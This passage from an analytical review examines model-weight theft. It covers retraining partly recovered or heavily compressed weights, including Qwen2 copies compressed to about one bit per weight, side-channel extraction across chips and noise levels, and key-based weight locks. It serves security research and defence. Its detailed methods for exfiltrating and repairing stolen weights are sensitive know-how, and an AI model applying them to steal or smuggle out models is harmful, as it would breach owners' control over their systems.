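|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 5,000 | 34% | 3.6% | 89% |
| Wider | 5,000 | 34% | 5% | 85% |
| Trained with dropout | 5,000 | 36% | 7% | 81% |
| Basic | 25,000 | 29% | 1.7% | 94% |
| Wider | 25,000 | 16% | 1.8% | 89% |
| Trained with dropout | 25,000 | 22% | 2.5% | 89% |

The thief could also use pictures from outside the target's training set. With 10,000 unlabelled pictures from STL-10, a similar collection, the shortfalls were 4%, 9% and 4.7%, close to the shortfalls with 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures.

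The scratch baseline is weak here too. Won and colleagues ended training soon after the loss stopped falling, and the scratch networks in the table trained for only 7 to 16 epochs. With five times as many pictures, the basic network's shortfall shrank by only five points, which suggests that its training ended too soon. For three other networks, the paper reports scratch shortfalls as high as 48.27 on a scale where 1 means no correct answers. Those figures may be percentages, but that would mean two of the networks did worse with more data.

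The comparison also seems to mix the benefit of the recovered weights with the benefit of training on the target's answers, since Won and colleagues describe distillation only for the damaged copies. Training a copy from random weights on the target's answers would separate the two. A better baseline would not change the finding that the repaired copies came within 7% of the target's accuracy with 5,000 pictures.

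Repair restored the copies' accuracy without restoring the target's weights. Won and colleagues tried to recover those weights by retraining very slowly, for 500 epochs. In some layers, the copy's weights were still farther from the target's than a layer of zeros would have been. The first and last layers generally came closer to the target's than the middle ones.

Copies recovered with many errors also shared fewer of the target's weaknesses, even after repair. For LeNet-5, a small classic image network, these repaired copies agreed with the target on 82% to 89% of adversarial examples, depending on how strongly the images were altered, compared with about 98% for unrepaired copies with few errors.

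### Known directions, uncertain signs

More recent experiments on incomplete weights fix larger pieces than single bits. Qaiss and colleagues reuse whole layers, while *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) uses rows, each holding the incoming weights of one neuron. In that paper, the thief recovers a row's direction (the ratios between its weights) but not its overall size or sign. The thief then estimates the biases, searches for the signs, fits the output layer and trains the remaining unknowns, while keeping the recovered rows fixed.

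A row's missing size matters less than its missing sign. The next layer can compensate for a row that is too large or too small, because ReLU networks have a rescaling symmetry, provided the bias changes in proportion. It generally can't compensate for a reversed sign, because the neuron then outputs zero for inputs that should activate it and activates for inputs that should give zero. An attacker using DeepSteal has the opposite problem, since the top bits give the signs but reveal little about the ratios between weights.

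The result is a complete classifier, but it doesn't yet show that a model can be stolen from its answers alone. Recovering the directions required the target's true weights at several points, for instance to check whether a recovered direction was correct. Replacing one of these uses with a method that needs no access to the weights made the signs less accurate. *Extraction meets Distillation* also cautions that close agreement between the finished copy and the target doesn't prove the signs are right, since later training can hide the errors.

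## Language-model weights recovered from a compressed copy

A thief can also compress the weights so heavily that the model barely works, then repair them later. Brown and colleagues tested this on two openly available language models as stand-ins for secret ones. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion weights, to 1.15 bits per weight and retrained it on a billion tokens. The retrained copy answered 54.9% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with the same architecture, trained on the same tokens from random weights, scored 25.6%, so starting from the compressed weights closed 95% of the gap between that model and the original.

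That comparison is more convincing than most in this field, because nobody could train a model from scratch to do well on MMLU with so little text. But Brown and colleagues tested only MMLU and how well the model predicts web text, and other research suggests that some abilities are much harder to repair.

### Storing weights in a codebook

Ordinary quantisation rounds each weight separately, whereas vector quantisation rounds several at once. For example, eight weights can be grouped into four pairs: (0.9, 1.1), (−1.2, 0.1), (1.1, 0.9) and (−0.8, −0.1). A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the pairs into clusters and represents each by its average. With two clusters, the averages are (1, 1) and (−1, 0). These averages form a codebook, and one bit per pair records which one to use. The eight weights take four bits, or half a bit each, and decompress to 1, 1, −1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 0.

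A second codebook can approximate the errors left by the first. Subtracting the decompressed values from the originals leaves (−0.1, 0.1), (−0.2, 0.1), (0.1, −0.1) and (0.2, −0.1). Running k-means on these gives the entries (−0.15, 0.1) and (0.15, −0.1). Adding the right entry from each codebook turns the first pair into (0.85, 1.1), and no weight is off by more than 0.05. Storage doubles to one bit per weight, while the mean squared error falls from 0.0175 to 0.00125.

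The codebooks take up space too. In this example they hold eight numbers, as many as the weights they replace, but a real codebook serves so many weights that it adds little storage per weight. *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (Babaoglu, Chen and Khisti, 2026) describes the general case, in which groups of g weights and M codebooks of 2ᴮ entries each take M × B / g bits per weight, plus the codebooks. One codebook of 256 entries for groups of 16 weights therefore takes half a bit per weight, plus the codebook.

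Brown and colleagues compressed each layer this way, repeating the subtraction step one to four times, and then added a scaling factor for each group. They chose the settings that gave the lowest mean squared error in the weights for a given size.

### Why a thief can compress harder

Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, so the compressed version has to work as it is. *Extreme Compression of Large Language Models via Additive Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2024) presents AQLM, a method designed for this purpose and aimed at 2 to 3 bits per weight. AQLM chooses codebook entries that keep each layer's outputs, rather than its weights, close to the original, and it comes with fast code for running the compressed model. A company that retrains such a model must also make sure the new weights still fit the compressed format.

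A thief can expand the compressed file into full-size weights and train each weight independently, so weights that shared a codebook entry can take different values again. The thief pays for the training only once, but the resulting model is the same size as the original, so this method is no use to someone who wants a smaller one.

For Qwen2-1.5B, Brown and colleagues trained on a total of a billion tokens, first from RedPajama, a large collection of ordinary text, and then from Magpie, a set of instructions with answers. The original model learned from more than 7 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), so they used about 0.014% as much data. For Qwen2-7B, which has about 7 billion weights, they used only 50 million tokens.

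### What the recovered copies scored

Brown and colleagues label the rows of their results "low", "medium" and "high compression". These labels are easy to misread because the "low compression" rows have the fewest bits per weight and so are the most compressed. The table below gives the bits per weight instead. Its C4 column shows the loss on a collection of web pages, where lower is better.

| Model and starting point | Bits per weight | Times smaller than 16-bit | MMLU | Share of MMLU gap closed | C4 loss | MMLU with AQLM |
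|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, random weights | – | – | 25.6 | 0% | 6.07 | – |
| 1.5B, compressed | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 74% | 4.27 | 24.1 |
| 1.5B, compressed | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 95% | 3.69 | 23.5 |
| 1.5B, compressed | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 97% | 3.33 | 50.7 |
| 1.5B, original | 16 | 1 | 56.5 | 100% | 3.28 | – |
| 7B, random weights | – | – | 27.4 | 0% | 6.0 | – |
| 7B, compressed | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 49% | 3.22 | 34.0 |
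| 7B, compressed | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 78% | 3.16 | 60.3 |
| 7B, compressed | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 88% | 2.81 | 65.6 |
| 7B, original | 16 | 1 | 70.5 | 100% | 2.55 | – |

The 1.15-bit copy is compressed about 14 times and lost 1.6 points on MMLU, but Brown and colleagues describe it as compressed 16 times "without reducing downstream performance".

The 1.15-bit copy lost more on ordinary text. A loss of L means that the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e⁻ᴸ, which is about 1 in 27 for the original and 1 in 40 for the copy. The larger model showed the opposite pattern. Its 1.5-bit copy closed 81% of the gap in C4 loss but 49% of the gap in MMLU score. Going from 1.5 to 2.26 bits barely changed the C4 loss but raised the MMLU score by almost 13 points. Fifty million tokens of training may be enough to make a damaged model fluent again but not to restore what it needs to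 answer exam questions.

The experiments don't show whether small models survive compression better than large ones. In the table, the small model closed 95% of the gap at 1.15 bits and the large one only 49% at 1.5, but the small model had 20 times as many training tokens, or more than 90 times as many per weight, and the two models have no compression level in common. Training both on the same number of tokens at the same number of bits would show how much size matters.

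At 3.01 bits, AQLM did about as well as the new method, and its C4 loss was slightly lower (2.74 versus 2.81). On the small model, its performance fell to chance at 1.15 bits and below. So the thief's approach helps mainly below about 2 bits per weight. Brown and colleagues don't say whether the AQLM models received the same retraining. If they didn't, the difference between the columns reflects both the compression method and the retraining.

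### What the random-weights control proves

The models that started from random weights had the same training as the copies and scored about 25% on MMLU, the score expected from guessing among four options. The thief's text alone therefore couldn't have taught a model to pass the exam, and the copies' MMLU scores depend on what survived in the compressed weights. Better tuning would hardly change this, since Qwen2-0.5B, a smaller public model, scores only 45.4% after training on 12 trillion tokens.

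The control is much weaker for C4 loss. Starting from random weights, the small model reached a loss of 6.07 with a billion tokens, while the large one reached 6.0 with a twentieth as many. The small model's training settings were presumably chosen for repairing a model rather than training one from scratch, and the final stage of training, on instructions, may have made its predictions of web text worse. For example, if a well-tuned model trained from scratch reached a loss of 4.5, the 0.58-bit copy would have closed 19% of the gap instead of 65%.

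Several other controls are missing, including the uncompressed original after the same billion tokens of training, which would be a fairer ceiling than the released original. The small model's MMLU score of 56.5 matches the score that the *Qwen2 Technical Report* gives for the version without instruction training. The developers' instruction-tuned version scores 52.4, so this kind of training can lower MMLU scores. If the thief's training lowers the score by a similar amount, the 1.15-bit copy may have lost almost nothing to compression.

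Brown and colleagues also don't report fidelity or how the compressed weights scored before retraining, and they didn't include a shuffled control. The missing control hardly matters for MMLU, since layer statistics contain no exam answers, but well-scaled weights alone could explain part of the improvement in C4 loss.

The most important missing comparison for judging the value of a theft is with an openly available model trained on the same tokens. Suppose Qwen2-1.5B had been secret. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* compares it with small models that were already public, of which Phi-2 has the best MMLU score, 52.7. The 1.15-bit copy scores about two points higher than Phi-2, while the 0.58-bit copy scores four points lower, although it closed 74% of the gap to random weights. Phi-2 is about twice as large, and further training might have changed its score. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024)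 gives a score of 60.9 for the successor, Qwen2.5-1.5B, which anyone can download and which outscores the original Qwen2-1.5B.

The thief gains roughly the target's lead over the best public model minus the loss from compression. If that loss stayed at 8 points, a target 20 points ahead would still be worth stealing at 0.58 bits, but if the target were only 5 points ahead, the thief would do better to download the public model.

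### The projection to a tenth of a bit

Brown and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion weights, might compress 160 times, to 0.1 bits per weight. They base this only on the mean squared error in the weights, which was low even at 0.1 bits. They didn't retrain the compressed model or test what it could do.

A low mean squared error may be weak evidence of accurate recovery, because the error depends on the size of the original weights. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, replacing them all with zero gives an error of 0.0004. Larger networks often have smaller individual weights, which could partly explain the finding that error falls with model size. Dividing the error by the variance of the weights would remove this effect.

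Information theory gives a rough idea of what to expect. Babaoglu and colleagues model the weights as independent draws from a bell curve. Under that assumption, the best possible compression to R bits per weight leaves an error of

D = σ² × 2⁻²ᴿ

where σ² is the variance of the weights. At 2.03 bits, the error is at least 6% of the variance. It rises to 20% at 1.15 bits, 45% at 0.58 bits and 87% at 0.1 bits. (Keeping only the sign of each weight, as a thief with DeepSteal's top bits can, leaves about 36% at one bit, compared with a limit of 25%.) By this estimate, the small Qwen2 model recovered most of its MMLU score from weights that were nearly half error, which is remarkable. But at 0.1 bits, hardly anything specific to the target would remain.

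Real weights have heavier tails than a bell curve and are not fully independent, so compression can do better than this, though it is unclear by how much. Brown and colleagues tried to make a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, harder to compress by training it on 100 million tokens with a penalty on correlations between the rows of its weight matrices. This made the model only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Either the penalty removed few of the correlations, or compression wasn't saving much space by using them.

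The size of the file also limits how much of the original model can be recovered, because decompression can't add information. At 0.1 bits per weight, Llama-3-70B would fit into 7 billion bits. Morris and colleagues estimate that language models can store about 3.6 bits per weight, so a model with 2 billion weights could hold that much. Any other information in the recovered model would have to come from retraining.

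Compressed models' performance has been tested only at well above the projected 0.1 bits per weight. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) found Llama-3-70B unusually robust to heavy compression, which supports the idea that large models are easier to compress, but the lowest setting it describes is 1.1 bits. *BTC-LLM* (2025) reports that its compressed models did about as well at 0.8 to 0.9 bits as at 1.11. In Mei, Kim and colleagues' *ShamAN-Q* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion weights predicted text as well at 0.8 bits as one compressed to 1.0 bits by an earlier method.

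Brown and colleagues' smaller tests also suggest an earlier limit. They compressed and retrained models from the Pythia family and plotted the loss against the number of bits. They say in the main text that performance starts to fall sharply at around 0.1 bits, but in the caption to the plots they give 0.5 to 0.6 bits for the smallest model and describe the trend for larger ones as less clear.

### How well retraining repairs other damaged models

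Developers face a similar repair problem when they shrink a model by quantising it or by pruning it, which removes some of its weights. Much of this work compares the repaired model only with the original. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also compares it with the same pruned architecture trained from random weights on the same text, which is the comparison that matters for a thief.

In one series, they trained a model with the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, removed 16 of its 32 layers, and retrained the rest. The table gives the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests. Guessing would score about 34%, and the model scored 68.6% before the layers were removed.

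| Retraining tokens | From random weights | From pruned weights | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 49.8% | 60.7% | 10.9 |
| 30 billion | 55.5% | 62.6% | 7.1 |
| 50 billion | 60.7% | 64.4% | 3.7 |
| 250 billion | 66.0% | 67.0% | 1.0 |
| 500 billion | 67.3% | 68.1% | 0.8 |

Training from the pruned weights on 10 billion tokens worked as well as training from random weights on 50 billion, so it needed a fifth of the data. Even the smallest budget here is ten times what Brown and colleagues used, so the large advantage they found over random weights fits the pattern.

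A pruned model can score no better than guessing and still be a good starting point for training, so a thief can't judge a damaged set of weights just by running it. Xu and colleagues also removed half the layers from the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta released. Its average score fell from 74.0% to 35.4%, which is about the level of guessing. After training on 10 billion tokens, it scored 61.9%, 12 points above the model that started from random weights. The same may have happened to the heavily compressed Qwen2 models.

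Damage spread thinly over the whole network seems easier to repair than missing layers. When Xu and colleagues removed half of the individual weights rather than half of the layers, the best retrained model reached 68.1% with 50 billion tokens, compared with 61.6% from random weights. It also stayed slightly ahead of a model trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. The baseline is somewhat unfair because, as Xu and colleagues point out, networks with a fixed pattern of missing weights are hard to train from a random start. Still, the result favours a thief who compresses the weights by quantisation, which leaves every layer in place and spreads the error across all of them.

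Quantised models need more retraining when their weights are stored in fewer bits. *ParetoQ* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2025) tested several small language models and found that training stopped helping after about 10 billion tokens at 3 or 4 bits and after about 30 billion at 2 bits or fewer. Starting from trained weights worked better than starting from random ones in every setting. The models with 2 bits or fewer never quite regained their full accuracy, and retraining changed their weights by about 40%, compared with 10 to 20% at 3 or 4 bits. The paper suggests that retraining at 2 bits or fewer built new representations instead of adjusting the old ones.

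Brown and colleagues' 2.03-bit copy came within a point of the original on MMLU with 1 billion tokens rather than 30 billion. It probably helped that the weights didn't have to stay in the compressed format, though the compression methods and tests also differed. If heavy compression does force a model to rebuild its representations, such a copy might match the original's accuracy while giving different answers, which makes the lack of a fidelity measurement a bigger problem.

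### Abilities that an exam score can hide

A model only has to favour one of four letters to answer an MMLU question. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) similarly criticises influential work on 1-bit models for relying mainly on loss and the probabilities of single tokens. Writing a program or working through a calculation takes hundreds of tokens in a row, and one wrong token can make the rest wrong.

Damaged models do much worse on such tasks. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) tested a public version of Llama-3.1 whose developers had removed half the layers and then retrained the model on about 94 billion tokens. It solved 23.9% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, about half the original's score. On short programming tasks, it scored only about a third as high as the original. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) found that retrained low-bit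 models still struggle with long chains of reasoning and often fail to finish an answer within a length that is enough for the original.

*ReCal* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It measured how far pruning shifted a model's predictions at each token, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The worst-affected fifth of the tokens accounted for more than 80% of the total divergence. Retraining reduced the divergence on these tokens from 2.11 to between 0.63 and 0.71, which still left the predictions noticeably different from the original model's. A long answer is likely to include several of these tokens, while a multiple-choice test may not include any.

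Developers also still have the undamaged model, which Brown and colleagues' thief lacks. They can use it as a teacher to repair the damaged one by distillation, which provides far more information per token than ordinary text does. *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026) used distillation with 10,000 artificial training samples to repair models with some layers at 2 bits, and recovered 80 to 95% of the lost accuracy on 9 of 12 tests. But *ShortOPD* (2026), which also used a teacher, restored only about two-thirds of a pruned model's score on tasks that require written answers.

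The choice of training text also determines which abilities come back. When *ShortOPD* left mathematics or programming out of the training prompts, recovery in that subject dropped sharply. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) found that the mix of training data affected 2-bit models' results on individual tasks more than the details of the optimisation did. A thief whose limited data is mostly web pages could therefore end up with a copy that passes exams and writes fluently but can't program.

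## How closely the hardware must match

Hardware can limit a theft at two points. A thief who uses a clone device to learn how weights affect power measurements needs a clone that behaves like the target's chip. The stolen weights may then work properly only on the chip they came from.

A method that learns to extract weights from one chip can fail on another chip of the same type, although training it on several chips largely solves this problem. Most stolen weights run on any computer. The exceptions are weights that the owner has tuned to one chip's flaws or locked with a key. Published tests of such locks rarely show whether the locked weights are still a better starting point for training than random numbers.

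### Two units of the same model

Siyadatzadeh and colleagues trained P2W's decoder on a clone device, which must be exactly the same type as the target device. They used the same model of test board for both, a CW313 with a SAM4S processor, but don't say whether these were two separate boards or one board reprogrammed between measurements. A real thief can't reprogram the target, so a theft always involves two units. If the experiments used only one, they leave out differences between units, a source of error that every thief would face.

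*A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (2024) explains that units of the same design give slightly different measurements because small differences in the distances between components change electrical properties such as resistance and capacitance. A common simplification is that a chip's power use is proportional to the number of binary ones in each product. Suppose each binary one draws 1.0 units of power on the clone and 1.1 on the target. A product with ten ones then draws 10 units on the clone and 11 on the target, so a decoder trained on the clone would mistake the target's product for one with eleven ones. The thief can correct a difference that affects the whole trace equally by rescaling every trace to the same average and spread, but differences that vary during the computation are harder to remove.

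Golder, Das and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Approaches Towards Deep-Learning Based Cross-Device Power Side Channel Attack*, measured how much differences between units matter, using 30 microcontrollers of one model from two production batches. Their classifier identified one byte of an encryption key, not the weights of a network, from a single power trace. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess is right 0.4% of the time. The classifier was right at least 99.99% of the time on the unit it was trained on, but its accuracy across units averaged 61.98%.

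Training on four units helped, but some other units still scored as low as about 8%. The worst results came from the second batch and from units in the first batch that happened to differ a lot. Golder and colleagues then added principal component analysis, which raised the average over all 30 units to 99.43% and the lowest score to 89.21%. They attribute this benefit to the way the method re-expresses the readings, not to the readings it discards. P2W already uses principal component analysis to shorten its traces, but Siyadatzadeh and colleagues don't mention training on more than one board.

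The production batch usually gets too little attention. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* describes a model trained on 10,000 traces from each of four devices that reached 99.9% accuracy on a device not used in training. Golder and colleagues warn that an earlier cross-device result, which their own work extends, was very optimistic because its few devices all came from one batch. A thief who buys a board today to copy a network from a product made three years ago will probably have a chip from a different batch.

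Tests on a single device can overstate accuracy by a factor of ten, according to earlier work cited in *Your Camera Can Hear You* (2026), a paper on eavesdropping through phone cameras. The paper lists three remedies: pooling measurements from several devices, learning features that don't vary between devices, and continuing to train on data from the target device. Further training on the target can be very efficient for breaking encryption, but it normally requires target measurements with known answers. The thief in P2W has no such measurements, because the target's weights are what the thief is trying to recover. Pooling is easier, since the boards are cheap and the thief can program as many as needed.

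A finished product also differs from a test board in ways that a second test board wouldn't reveal. The same processor may be on a different circuit board, with different components on its power supply. Timing is another difficulty, because P2W and Golder and colleagues both measured with ChipWhisperer, a laboratory platform that starts every recording at exactly the right moment. Golder and colleagues had to add a separate alignment procedure to handle recordings that were out of step by up to 50 readings. P2W's recordings cover a whole run of the network and can contain millions of readings, so two clocks that differ by 50 parts per million would drift 50 readings apart within the first million.

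None of this shows that P2W would fail on a second unit. P2W needs only rough estimates of the weights, and further training can correct some of the copy's errors, whereas a guess at a byte of an encryption key is either right or wrong. A simple experiment would settle the matter by training the decoder on several boards, recording the target's trace on a board from another batch, and comparing the resulting copy with one made from a trace of a training board.

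### Realistic noise

The method that Qaiss and colleagues simulated checks each candidate weight against measurements of the target, so it doesn't need a matching clone device. But it takes many more measurements of the target, and the number depends heavily on how noisy the target's chip is.

Qaiss and colleagues added random noise to their simulated traces and counted how many the thief then needed to make a working copy of their small classifier. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the error in each reading. It is on the same scale as the signal, which is the number of bits that change in a 16-bit number and so can't exceed 16. Without noise, about 5,000 traces were enough. The thief needed about 200,000 at σ = 4 and about 400,000 at σ = 8. At σ = 16, 800,000 were not enough.

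Qaiss and colleagues estimated how noisy a real chip is using data from BarraCUDA, an earlier experiment that measured a graphics processor of the kind used in robots and other small devices. The published data don't give the noise level directly, so they simulated the same experiment at different noise levels until the simulated attack did about as well as the real one. The best match was σ = 850, more than 50 times the largest possible signal.

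The table shows what the thief recovered at that noise level with 12.24 million traces. Each percentage is the share of weights recovered with every bit correct.

| Target (EfficientNet, an image network) | First layer, 864 weights | Second layer, 288 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, with all earlier values given to the thief | 85.76% | 76.39% |
| Trained weights, with the thief relying on its own earlier results | 33.9% | 1.74% |

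The first row reproduces BarraCUDA's conditions, in which the thief always knows the correct values of the weights and inputs before the one under attack. In the second row, every mistake affects the recovery of later weights, as it would in a real theft. The thief recovered only 5 of the 288 weights in the second layer. With the small classifier, the thief recovered only 38.3% of the first layer.

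More traces would help, but the number needed to average out random noise normally grows in proportion to σ². By that rule, going from σ = 8 to σ = 850 would raise the number needed for the small classifier from 400,000 to about 4.5 billion. Collecting them would take 52 days of uninterrupted measurement at a thousand traces per second. Qaiss and colleagues describe the growth in their results as exponential, which would make the true number even higher.

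At first sight, these results suggest that P2W's single trace contains too little information to be useful. If the signal in each reading has a standard deviation of about 2 bits and the noise has σ = 850, the standard formula for a noisy channel, ½ log₂(1 + signal variance / noise variance), gives four millionths of a bit of information per reading. With one reading for each of the 17,921 weights in P2W's diabetes network, the whole trace would contain less than a tenth of a bit, and a few extra readings per weight would make no practical difference.

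But the two experiments used very different chips. A graphics processor runs many multiplications at once, and the others add noise to the one the thief is studying, whereas P2W's microcontroller runs them one at a time. On the same type of processor as P2W's, Fillo and colleagues recovered a single weight exactly from 171 traces, after extensive practice with a clone. That experiment was easier in several ways, but 171 is about 70,000 times smaller than 12.24 million. A 2024 survey by Horváth, Lauret and colleagues, also titled *SoK*, likewise describes physical attacks on neural networks in general as highly platform dependent.

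The networks and the aims differed too. EfficientNet is much deeper than P2W's networks, and Qaiss and colleagues used 16-bit floating-point numbers, whose rounding hides small differences between weights. They think that networks using whole numbers, which are common on small devices, may be easier to attack. Their score counts a weight as wrong even if only its last bit is wrong, an error that would hardly affect a copy. The score therefore doesn't show whether a thief with 1.74% of the weights exactly right also has useful approximations of many others.

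Qaiss and colleagues' results show that P2W's success depends on a low-noise chip, but they don't refute the method. Siyadatzadeh and colleagues don't report how noisy their chip was. Researchers could measure this by running the same network on the same input many times, because any variation between the traces must be noise. They could then add artificial noise to the recorded traces in steps and train a copy at each step. If the copies remained just as good when the trace was almost pure noise, their accuracy would have to come from something other than the target's weights. If the copies got steadily worse, their accuracy at each noise level would show which other chips the method could work on.

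### Weights tuned to the flaws of one chip

Once a thief has the weights of an ordinary digital network, the choice of hardware hardly matters. A weight of 0.25 multiplied by an input of 2 gives 0.5 on any digital chip, and rounding differences between chips are usually too small to change an answer. The copy can run on a laptop even if the target ran in a medical device.

Some newer chips multiply using electrical currents. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, which determines how much current flows at a given voltage. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, so the current through each cell is the product of an input and a weight. The currents from a column of cells add up on a shared wire, and a converter turns the total into a digital number. Computing inside the memory saves the energy that other chips spend on moving weights between memory and processor. It also rules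 out encrypting the stored weights, because the cells must hold the actual values to compute with them.

An ideal converter might output 12 for totals between 11.5 and 12.5, and 13 for totals between 12.5 and 13.5, but random manufacturing variations shift these thresholds by different amounts on every chip. *New Security Challenges on Machine Learning Inference Engine* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2020) proposes using these shifts to protect the weights. The owner fine-tunes them for each chip to compensate for its errors, so they work badly on any other chip.

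Suppose the right output is 13 and the original weights give a total of 12.6. On the owner's chip, the thresholds are 0.4 too high, so the converter outputs 13 only from 12.9 upwards, and 12.6 becomes 12. Fine-tuning raises the weights a little until the total is 13.0 and the output is right. A thief copies these weights to a second chip whose thresholds are 0.6 too low. That chip's converter outputs 14 from 12.9 upwards, so the total of 13.0 becomes 14. One such error would do little harm, but the shifts affect totals throughout the network.

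Engineers normally try to keep these shifts small, but Huang and colleagues prefer them large for security. They compared two kinds of converter with 32 possible outputs. One uses 31 separate comparison circuits, each with its own error, and these errors partly cancel out. The other uses a single circuit repeatedly, so its errors are all in the same direction and the total deviation is larger. They recommend the second kind because the owner has to retrain the network for each chip anyway. Their evidence comes from simulated circuits and an eight-layer network for CIFAR-10.

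Weights stolen from one chip are probably still useful on another to a thief who can train, although Huang and colleagues describe them as useless there. Their description is fair for a thief who only wants to load the weights and run them. The owner started with an ordinary trained network and adjusted it slightly for one chip. The result should still contain nearly everything the network had learned, with small errors throughout, much like the approximate weights that other thieves recover from measurements. If the owner can adapt the network to a new chip by fine-tuning, a thief with some labelled data could presumably do the same, or adapt it to an ordinary computer, which doesn't have the converters' errors.

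They also propose a protection that reorders each layer's input channels according to a secret key. The chip uses the key to put each layer's outputs into the order that the next layer expects. Reordering neurons is harmless when the next layer's weights are reordered to match, but without the key the orders don't match, and each group of weights receives the wrong channel. Each group stays intact, so this is milder than the shuffled controls in transfer-learning experiments, which scatter individual weights across a layer. More of the weights' value as a starting point might therefore survive.

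Ageing can serve the same purpose as manufacturing errors. Huang and colleagues describe an earlier proposal for chips built from memristors, memory cells whose properties change with use. As the cells change, the network gradually loses accuracy, and the chip has to retrain itself on encrypted data from the owner, which only an authorised user can decrypt. A thief who takes the weights from an aged chip would also need data to restore them, so the protection is strongest against thieves who have little data. However, even a worn network may need far fewer examples than one starting from random weights.

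### Networks that need a key

Other protections tie the weights to a secret key. *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models* (Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava, 2020) describes an early example, the "hardware protected neural network" (HPNN). The owner can publish the weights because only a chip containing the key can use them properly.

The key affects a selection of neurons in the hidden layers, with one bit for each. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, write the value that enters a neuron's ReLU as

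z = (−1)ᴷ (a · x + b)

where x is the input, a and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and K is the key bit. If K is 0, nothing changes. If K is 1, the chip reverses the sign. Take a neuron with weights (2, −1), no bias and a key bit of 1. For the input (1, 3), the weighted sum is −1, the chip turns it into 1, and ReLU passes it on. Without the key, ReLU turns the −1 into zero, and the next layer receives nothing from this neuron.

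The owner fixes the key before training begins, so training fits the weights to it. Chakraborty and colleagues found that running the trained networks without the key lowered their accuracy by 73 to 80%, depending on the network and the dataset. Li, Zhao and colleagues later concluded that this kind of locking is insecure.

*A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* locks the inputs instead. The owner divides each picture into small blocks, scrambles the pixels in every block with a key, and trains the network on the scrambled pictures. Scrambling can mean moving pixels, inverting some of them or encrypting their values. The network's weights are undamaged, but because it was trained on scrambled pictures, it does badly on ordinary ones.

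Developers can also encrypt the weights after training. *Deep-Lock* uses a substitution table and a key to replace the binary form of every weight with another. In *Device-Bind Key-Storageless Hardware AI Model IP Protection*, Pan, Dong and colleagues (2022) rearrange a layer's weights and then change each one by adding or subtracting a number between 0 and 1.

Pan and colleagues' key comes from a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose response depends on random variations in its manufacture. In their version, tiny differences in signal delay decide whether each bit is 0 or 1. The device can regenerate the key when needed, so it never has to store it. Temperature and voltage also affect the delays, so an error-correcting code repairs any wrong bits. For an authorised user, the hardware must match exactly, because a second chip of the same model has different delays and produces a different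 key.

### What fine-tuning achieved

All four locks reduce accuracy to nearly that of guessing, at least in their stronger settings. Their designers also considered a thief who trains the locked network further on a small set of labelled pictures. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. It also includes networks that Jagielski and colleagues and Rakin and colleagues trained from random weights on similar amounts of data, because most of the papers on locks give no such baseline.

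| Starting point | Labelled pictures | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights (Jagielski and colleagues) | 250 | 53.4% |
| Encrypted weights, first layer only (Pan and colleagues) | 500 | 30.1% |
| Encrypted weights, all layers (Pan and colleagues) | 500 | 14.7% |
| Trained on pictures with moved pixels | 500 | 38.3% |
| Trained on pictures with moved pixels | 1,000 | 46.7% |
| Random weights (Jagielski and colleagues) | 1,000 | 73.5% |
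| Random weights (Jagielski and colleagues) | 4,000 | 86.5% |
| Random weights (Rakin and colleagues) | 4,096 | 72.7% |
| HPNN, as reported in *Deep-Lock* | 5,000 | 78.5% |
| *Deep-Lock* | 5,000 | about 10% |
| Trained on pictures with moved pixels | 10,000 | 86.3% |

The table gives no evidence that locked weights are a better starting point than random ones. With 1,000 pictures or fewer, every locked network did worse than a well-trained network that started from random weights. With 10,000 pictures, the network trained on moved pixels only matched one that started from random weights and had 4,000. The comparison is imperfect because the results come from different networks and training procedures, and Jagielski and colleagues used a target model's answers as labels, which may teach more than ordinary labels.

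Whether HPNN's score of 78.5% beats training from scratch depends on the baseline. It is about 6 points better than Rakin and colleagues' training from scratch and 8 points worse than Jagielski and colleagues', both of which used slightly less data. *Deep-Lock* also gives 82.43% for HPNN on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with 6,000 training pictures, but it reports no network trained from random weights on the same pictures. Li, Zhao and colleagues relay a finding from the original HPNN paper that fine-tuning from a randomly chosen wrong key took more computation than training from scratch. This is evidence against using HPNN's locked weights as a starting point, but it concerns only computation, and the weights might still have reduced the amount of data needed.

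In *Deep-Lock*, locked networks retrained with 10% of the training data never did better than guessing on any of three datasets. One of these was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on which even simple classifiers get about 90% right with that much data, so the locked weights were clearly a worse starting point than random ones. This is probably because of their size. If the network uses 32-bit numbers, scrambling the exponent bits makes almost half of the weights larger than 1,000, and gradient descent can hardly recover from such a start.

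A thief who finds that the locked weights hinder training can throw them away and start from random ones. The lock in *Deep-Lock* can therefore at most take away the value of the stolen weights, which leaves the thief with the scratch baseline. Scores far below that baseline, such as 10%, mainly show that the thief in the experiment used a poor strategy.

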